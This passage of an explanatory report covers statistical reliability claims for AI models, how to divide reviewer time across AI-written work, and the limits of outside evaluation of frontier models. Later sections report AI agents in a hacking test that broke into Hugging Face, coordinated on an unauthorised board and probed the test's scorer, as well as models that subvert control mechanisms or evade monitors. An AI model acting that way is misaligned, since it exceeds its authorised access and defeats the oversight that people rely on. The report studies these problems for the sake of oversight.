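- If there is exactly one failure, continue to 500 tests, and make the same claim if there are no more failures.
- Otherwise, make no claim.

A system with a true rate of 1% would pass this plan 4.9% of the time. A system with a rate of 0.1% would pass 92% of the time, compared with 74% if the clinic instead required 300 clean tests.

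This plan suits failures that the clinic can occasionally tolerate. But if an assistant leaks a patient's record, the clinic has to fix the fault and start a new count of clean tests for the fixed version. Littlewood and Wright (1997) address the same problem for software whose operators must remove every known fault, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. A simple way to solve the problem is to limit the number of versions in advance and divide the permitted 5% risk of a false claim among them. With at most three versions, each would need 408 clean tests instead of 300 to support a claim of "below 1%".

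Some teams want to check the results continuously and stop at any time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence bound that remains valid however the team decides to stop. This flexibility requires many more tests when failures are rare. With this bound, 300 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%, and supporting a claim of below 1% takes about 32,000.

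A tool from the UK AI Security Institute reduces the number of test runs by stopping once an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that the tool would have cut 57–97% of the planned runs in nine trials while barely changing the scores. Those trials required an uncertainty interval less than 5 percentage points wide. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool by default requires an interval five times narrower, here 1 point, which is still far too wide to support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000". This stricter requirement applies only to rates near zero, so a team using the tool for safety tests should score failures as 1 and passes as 0.

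Stopping after a fixed number of rounds of red teaming and repair is harder to justify. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that such rounds eventually remove every weakness from a finite list if testers always have some chance of finding each one and every repair works and lasts. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each remaining one in each round, 199 rounds would be enough for 95% confidence that none was left. But if new tools or longer conversations keep adding attacks, some may remain no matter how long the team continues.

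### Wording the claim

Zhao recommends that a reliability claim name the version, the users, the conditions and the uncertainty. If the clinic's tests and campaigns all came out clean, it could write:

"Version 4 of the assistant, with its 1 October settings, sent no patient's information to the wrong person in 3,000 tests based on a random sample of September's messages. The clinic's check detects about 90% of such leaks. If the assistant behaves in use as it did in the tests, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 900 messages like these would cause a leak. Two red teams, working separately for 40 hours each, also found no leak. The same procedure flagged 18 of 20 assistants with planted faults and 2 of 20 without them. These results do not cover other versions, new tools or messages in other languages."

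At 100 messages a day, this claim still allows a leak about every nine days. If the clinic can't accept that, it needs many more tests or a safeguard that works even when the assistant fails, such as software that stops the assistant from sending records to anyone but the patient.

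## Dividing limited reviewer hours

An organisation that uses AI to produce more work usually has about the same number of people to check it. Its reviewers then have less time for each output, so the organisation has to choose which outputs they read carefully.

### Output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

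The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
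| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, the company had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

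Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that they became careless. They also don't seem to have approved AI-written code without checking it. AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality did not decline.

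A flat revert rate can't show whether review stayed thorough, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Thorough reviewers stop 20, and developers later revert 10 of the 30 that get through. Hurried reviewers stop only 10, so 40 get through. If fewer developers now know the code well, they may again notice and revert only 10. The revert rate is about 1% both times, but the number of faulty changes left in the program has risen from 20 to 30.

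He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the week after each merge. Pull request authors opened a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written pull request than after others, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier. The researchers had no data on incidents or on which files each fix changed. A company could get a better answer by running the same seeded test before and after its output grows.

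Public code projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports fewer human comments per thousand lines on both AI-written and other pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though people may have read some without commenting. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than those written by people.

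### Correcting drafts, and skipping the check

Correcting a poor draft can take longer than writing the text from scratch. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies for 700 messages from a large US health system. On one set of 300 messages, the clinician would have kept only about 7% of the average draft from three small, unadapted models. The drafts contained about 26% of what the clinician wanted to say.

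Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* concludes that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't time anyone. Their measure also takes one clinician's reply as the target, so a different but equally good draft would count as needing heavy editing. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when the physician edits less than 30% of the content.

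The time saved also depends on whether the physician checks the draft against the patient's record. Suppose a reply normally takes 4 minutes: 1.5 to look at the record and 2.5 to type. With a draft, the physician reads it for 1 minute, looks at the record for 1.5 and rewrites half the text in 1.25. That comes to 3.75 minutes, a saving of 15 seconds. A physician who skips the record finishes in 2.25 minutes and saves seven times as much, but can no longer catch a wrong dose that looks plausible.

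In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz studied why service workers skip such checks. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees. In one, participants played staff at a marketing agency who received AI-written posts for a clothing shop, along with the correct opening hours and delivery terms. Le and Kunz told some participants that they were responsible for verifying all the content and would have to justify their work to a manager.

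Participants with less responsibility for checking were more likely to neglect it and to approve content with errors. A complex task combined with a heavy workload made this worse. Among people inclined to skip checks, those whose work depended on teammates were less willing to check than those who worked independently, perhaps because they expected someone else to do it. Holding people accountable for the result rather than for following a procedure weakened the link between neglecting checks and accepting errors.

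These were role-plays, so they can't show how large the effects are in a real job. They suggest that an organisation should name one person who answers for each output. But that person also needs enough time to check, because if a manager doubles their workload, the pressure to skip checks will grow even though the responsibility is clear.

### Expertise is a separate limit

Extra time helps only if the reviewer can recognise the fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores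 of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they saw problems that a general reviewer could easily miss. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent gave two conflicting descriptions of its proposed method, and Viet Nguyen recognised that the method was identical to a published one under one description and a fraction of another published method under the other. Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but rejected its claim that no working signal could exist.

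The other question was about controlling the personas of language models. David Africa saw that the agent had missed the purpose of the original work, which was to map personality traits in a way that developers could use to train future personas. He also flagged one result as surprising because he knew of no public paper that had reported it. A reviewer without that knowledge might have overlooked the most useful finding in the paper.

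A separate AI referee raised many of the same faults as the authors, such as the hand-picked traits in the persona paper, and never accepted either paper in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones and usually recommended a "weak reject". Another AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. The authors mostly contributed the judgment of which faults were fatal.

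Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written both papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the AI referee would have recognised a good paper, because both were bad. They studied only two partly because each needed specialists who could spend days reviewing it.

A simple model shows why a generalist reviewer's time can't replace an expert's. Suppose a generalist can recognise 60% of the faults in some kind of output and an expert 95%, and that each finds 63% of their recognisable faults after 10 minutes, 86% after 20 and 98% after 40. The generalist then finds 52% of all faults in 20 minutes and 59% in 40, while the expert finds 60% in 10. The generalist could instead check figures and references, leaving the expert to judge whether the method makes sense.

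### Splitting 20 hours

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A software team has 20 hours a week to review 200 AI-written changes. It labels 40 of them high-risk because they affect payments or passwords, and 30% of these are faulty. The other 160 are low-risk, and 5% of them are faulty. The batch therefore contains 12 + 8 = 20 failures. A reviewer who spends t minutes on a faulty change finds the fault with probability

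1 − exp(−t/10)

which is 45% after 6 minutes and 86% after 20.

If the reviewers spend 6 minutes on every change, they find 9.0 of the 20 failures on average. They can find more by spending each minute where it is most likely to reveal a failure. The first minute on a high-risk change has about a 3% chance of revealing one, compared with 0.5% for a low-risk change. The chance falls as the review continues, because the reviewer has probably already found the failure if there is one. After about 18 minutes on a high-risk change, the next minute is no more likely to reveal a failure than the first minute on a low-risk change.

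Each high-risk change should therefore get about 18 minutes more than each low-risk one (exactly 10 × ln 6, because faults are six times as common in high-risk changes). With 20 hours available, that means about 20 minutes for each high-risk change and 2.4 minutes for each low-risk one.

| Plan | Minutes per high-risk change | Minutes per low-risk change | High-risk failures found | Low-risk failures found | Total found |
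|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Best split | 20.3 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 12.1 |
| High-risk only | 30 | 0 | 11.4 | 0 | 11.4 |

If the team spent equal time on every change, it would need about 31 hours to find as many failures as it would find in 20 hours with the best split.

This counts every failure as equally bad. If some failures do more harm than others, the team should multiply each group's failure rate by its average harm per failure. If a failure in a low-risk change did six times as much harm as one in a high-risk change, all 200 changes should get the same time.

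The formula also assumes that reviewers can find faults as soon as they start reading. If they first need two minutes to understand a change, a 2.4-minute reading is almost useless. The best plan is then to spend about 26 minutes on each high-risk change and nearly 8 on each of about 23 low-risk ones, and to skip the other 137.

### When the risk labels are wrong

Wrong labels can eliminate the gain. Suppose 20 of the 40 changes labeled high-risk are actually low-risk, and 20 high-risk changes are labeled low-risk. The changes labeled high-risk then include 7 failures, and those labeled low-risk include 13. Reviewers using the split that was best with correct labels would find only 8.9 of these 20 failures, slightly fewer than if they divided their time equally. If the labels were no better than chance, reviewers using that split would find 6.9.

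The team might not notice the mistake. Reviewers would find 2.8 failures a week in the low-risk pile instead of 1.7, a difference the team could easily attribute to chance. In the high-risk pile they would find 6.1 instead of 10.4, but the team could take that drop as a sign that the AI had improved.

To test the labels, the team should give a random sample of low-risk changes the same full review as the high-risk ones. If it reads 10 of these a week for 20 minutes each and splits the remaining time as well as it can, it finds 11.7 failures a week instead of 12.1. After ten weeks and 100 full reviews, it should have found about 4 failures in the sample if the failure rate among low-risk changes is really 5%, and about 9 if it is 10%. That is enough to suggest when the labels are useless, but not to detect small errors in them.

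The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the changes that look suspicious, they will overestimate the failure rate and learn nothing about faulty changes that look safe. They also shouldn't see a change's risk label before reading the change, because they are likely to read one marked "low-risk" more quickly.

### Ways to save expert time

The same 20 hours go further if each output takes less time to check or there are fewer outputs. The table extends the example, with the time divided as well as possible in every row after the first.

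| Arrangement | Failures found | Failures left | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 9.0 of 20 | 11.0 | 5.7% |
| Split by risk label | 12.1 of 20 | 7.9 | 4.2% |
| Split by a model's flags instead | 12.9 of 20 | 7.1 | 3.8% |
| Split by risk label, checking takes half the time | 15.7 of 20 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| Split by risk label, half as many outputs | 7.8 of 10 | 2.2 | 2.3% |

Asking for output that is easier to check is usually the best place to start, because it takes none of the reviewers' time. A team can require small changes, each with a test that fails without the change and passes with it. A clinic can require each claim to cite the line of the patient's record that supports it. The table is based on the assumption that such requirements halve the checking time, but a team would have to measure the actual reduction. The requirements help reviewers check correctness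 more than judgment. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent supplied a script that reproduced all its results, but the script couldn't show whether the experiments had been worth running.

Formal proof can replace much more of the reading, but only for claims that people can state exactly. The author writes the claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. An expert no longer has to read the proof, however long it is, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, that the definitions are the usual ones, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. The program will accept a proof of anything if the assumptions contradict each other.

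In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only some had formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Suppose half had formal proofs, and an expert needs 10 hours to referee an ordinary manuscript but only one hour to check a formal statement. The formal proofs would cut the total reviewing time from 7,220 hours to about 3,970, and over 90% of that would go to the manuscripts without them. Formal proof also can't show whether a theorem is interesting, and it can't be used to check a reply to a worried patient, because nobody can formally define a good one.

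Screening by a model works like another risk label. If the model flags 60% of the failures and 10% of the sound changes, as in the table, reviewers get 30 flagged changes, 12 of them faulty. They spend about 24 minutes on each flagged change and 3 on each of the rest. If they stopped reading the unflagged changes, they would miss all 8 failures among them. A screen therefore needs the same random audit as the labels. The time people spend on its false objections also counts against it.

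An organisation may already have material for testing a screen. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 exchanges from Stanford Health Care, each with the patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply. The clinicians' edits help locate errors in the drafts with little extra work, but they are an incomplete guide because physicians miss many errors in such drafts.

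Producing less is the surest way to give each output more review time, but it gives up some useful work. In the example, halving the number of changes lowers the residual failure rate as much as halving the checking time does, but delivers half as many changes. This is worthwhile when the extra changes matter little or a failure would be very damaging. It is hard to do when managers reward volume, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, which set its target in merged pull requests. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A team can also limit how many changes each developer may have waiting for review, so that developers slow down when the queue is full and reviewers don't have to rush.

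## Testing frontier models with limited time, expertise and access

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety claims. It mostly works within limits that the developer sets, whereas an organisation can decide how to divide its own reviewers' hours. These limits matter most for frontier models, the most capable ones, because these models need the longest tests and their developers are often in a hurry to release them.

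### What an outside evaluation needs

An evaluator needs time with the model, people who know the subject, computing power, and human results to compare with the model's. It may also need checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), logs, and conversations with the staff who built the model. What an evaluator misses depends on which of these it lacks.

| What is short | What is likely to go unseen |
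|---|---|
| Calendar days | Failures that appear only in long tasks, or that a late fix introduces |
| Specialists | Dangerous or wrong answers that look ordinary to anyone else |
| Computing power | Rare failures, and those that take many attempts to produce |
| Human comparison data | How far the model's abilities go beyond the longest tasks that people have tried |
| Checkpoints | Bad behaviour that one stage of training created and a later stage hid |
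| Logs of training and internal use | Misconduct that happened outside the evaluator's own tests |
| Contact with staff | Problems that employees know about and the evaluator didn't think to look for |

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example of why training records matter from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. A model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down may be safe, or its developer may have trained it to pass that test. An evaluator can tell which by reading the training data, but not by sending prompts alone.

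Evaluators also have to protect their test questions, because a developer who sees them could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protects the test's validity, but it doesn't help the evaluator see what happens inside the company.

### Days before release

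In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's new model o3, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI said automated testing had made the process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

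Automation works well for fixed tests, which a program can run overnight. It helps less with the work that follows, because someone still has to read the strange transcripts, decide which failures are real and think of new attacks. The report gives only calendar time, so we can't tell how many hours of testing either model received.

Short testing windows remained common in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

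If an evaluator needs two days to connect its tools and check that they work, a four-day window leaves two days for tests and a 20-day window leaves 18, so a window five times as long allows nine times as much testing. Some tests don't fit in the shorter window. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied each worked for six days, which was SecureBio's entire window including the weekend, and somebody then had to read their output.

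Longer windows are possible. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen found that METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, apparently the longest documented window among recent models. METR worked actively for three weeks and shared preliminary results six days before the release. Even then, OpenAI had only those six days to fix anything METR found and have METR test the fix.

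Testers with little time may also have to test an unfinished model. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final version was bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. An evaluator can check for differences with little extra work by repeating a random tenth of its tests on the released version. If the failure rate changes noticeably, the earlier results don't apply to that version.

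Testers with limited time, expertise or access also drop custom training early. A model that refuses to answer may still contain a great deal of relevant knowledge, so testers may need to train it further on relevant material to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A quick test of the newer models with ordinary prompts would measure how often they refuse, but not what they could do if someone removed the refusals.

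### A minimum period before internal use

Developers often use a new model themselves for months before releasing it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues that tests just before release come too late for some risks, because employees can misuse a model, the model can misbehave inside the company, and thieves can steal it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example in which OpenAI found new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access.

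Delaying only the public release could leave much of the danger in place. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise it can keep using its strongest model to build the next one, while outsiders know less about what that model can do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators with the power to block internal use.

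Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, half of what AEF-1 says is often necessary. Sixty days would include about 43 business days, enough for a full evaluation, some repairs and a second round of tests. But a waiting period doesn't guarantee access, so a developer could wait 60 days and give outsiders the model only for the last four.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the independent blog Tech Trenches, points out a weakness in the voluntary version. Work on safety and security is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic itself decides what counts. Researchers who use the model to find flaws in a training method, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable. An outside evaluator with access to the computing logs could check how the company used the model, but would still need a written rule for classifying work that does both.

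It is also unclear when the 60-day wait should start, because a developer may keep training a model after it first becomes useful. If each update restarts the wait, developers will have a reason to describe large changes as small. If updates don't restart it, the version in use after 60 days may differ from the one outsiders tested.

Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so one that waited 60 to 90 days while its competitors didn't could lose most of its lead. That is a good argument for applying the same rule to every company, but it doesn't show that 60 days is the right length.

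No law yet appears to set a minimum time or level of access for outside testing. NPR found in autumn 2026 that no law required such testing and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, American developers agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

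### Too few long tasks

More time won't help an evaluator who has no suitable tests. METR's suite for measuring time horizons had 228 tasks in 2026, but only 5 would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

If a model completes all five of the longest tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 48% to 100%, so it might still fail about half of them. If it completes three, the interval runs from 15% to 95%. One undetected case of cheating would move the score by 20 percentage points. The higher of METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 270 hours, therefore depends heavily on extending a curve beyond almost all the tasks METR tested.

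How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If people need 12 hours for tasks that METR estimated at 24 hours, a model that completes half of them has a time horizon of 12 hours rather than 24.

Adding longer tasks to the suite is expensive. To time three experts on each of 20 new 16-hour tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for 960 hours of skilled work, or 24 working weeks, even if nobody gave up. Without such tasks, two models that complete nearly everything in the suite may look equally capable even if one can work unsupervised for much longer. A company that planned to add safeguards when a model's time horizon reached 40 hours might not notice when it did.

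The people needed to design and judge such tests are also scarce. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Newer systems make their work harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that each step from one model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

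### What six days could establish

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what evaluators can learn in a short time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, then examined the records at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total after being invited back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

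METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take almost 1,170 hours, about eight times the 144 hours that three people work in six eight-hour days. They may have done more work off site, but they could not have read everything.

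So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they called "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

A short investigation can prove that something happened, but establishing motives is harder. A few dozen messages are enough to show that the agents were communicating, and anyone with the logs can recheck a count of how many took part. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal its answers, but that conclusion depends on which messages the investigators read and how they interpreted them.

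The investigators couldn't establish in six days that nothing else happened. Even if they had read a random sample of 300 of the 70,000 messages that the AI agents had passed over and found nothing important, the upper 95% confidence limit would still allow for almost 700 important ones.

Investigators of a single incident also cannot learn much about its causes unless they can see how the company trained the model. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposal for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

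### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

After the incident, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against attempts to control them | Six people, four months, staff contacts that OpenAI approves |
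| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are among the most detailed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says that it will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control them. The newsletter TheZvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

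1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversive reasoning means little if the monitors would miss most of it. Apollo should therefore first measure how well the monitors work.

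UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed to give the researchers relevant code and training data, results of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Readers may then learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to check the evidence.

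Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the logs. If neither happens, Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm the statement and how that limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

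Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from calling about a safety problem.

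Tomek Korbak, a fired OpenAI safety researcher who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop. TheZvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and ask OpenAI for a statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

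That may well be true, and the access is more than evaluators usually get. But the critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards helps explain why the four sets of terms differ, but not why they are narrower than what Altman offered.

By early December, Apollo was also complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo might find no encouragement of subversion in that part even if there was plenty in another, and its first claim would remain untested for the model as a whole.

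The restriction on Transluce could distort its public results in a different way. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests miss 10% and 15% of the deceptive answers from two released models, and 50% of those from an internal model. The public report could give only the first two figures. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so somebody outside the company's management would see the third figure, but customers and other researchers would not.

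Wider access would also require more people. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

Rough arithmetic supports him. Six people working for four months have about 4,000 hours. If they spend half of that reading transcripts at five minutes each, they can read 24,000, or about one in 400 from a training run with 10 million. If they read a random sample of that size, found no failures, and would have recognised any that were there, they could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 8,000. But they could easily miss a failure that occurred in 100 of the 10 million transcripts.

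### Independence

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to criticise that developer. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It otherwise takes no payment from them, but some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

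Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a larger conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies already run a joint business selling AI to other firms. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

That is a sensible rule for commercial ties, but a ban on all ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed the safety of nuclear systems, told NPR that experts in a small field have probably crossed paths during their careers. An evaluator can limit the influence of such ties by having one person without them choose the tests before any results arrive, and another such person decide which findings count as failures.

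### What to disclose

Readers can't judge an outside evaluation without knowing its conditions. According to the technical report for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which miclchen quotes, outside groups had black-box access to a checkpoint "for a number of weeks". Black-box access means they could only send inputs and read outputs. "A number of weeks" could be two or eight, and the phrase doesn't indicate how many people did the testing.

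AEF-1 includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Transluce will use it and also publish which extra access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. These extra disclosures are especially useful because a report that lists only what an evaluator examined can make a narrow test look complete.

An evaluator with a short window could write something like this:

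"Three of us spent 96 hours over four business days testing the 3 May checkpoint. The developer released a later version on 12 May, and we repeated 40 of our 400 tests on it. We could read the model's reasoning, but not its training data or any logs of internal use. The developer chose the two employees we spoke to, and declined our request for a version without safety filters. We made up to 20 attempts at each scenario. We did not test tasks longer than eight hours, languages other than English, or several agents working together. The developer paid for computing but not for our time. It also removed one example from this report."

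If the clinic planned to run several copies of its assistant together on the released model, it could see from this statement that nobody outside the developer had tested that arrangement, and that it should start its own tests there.
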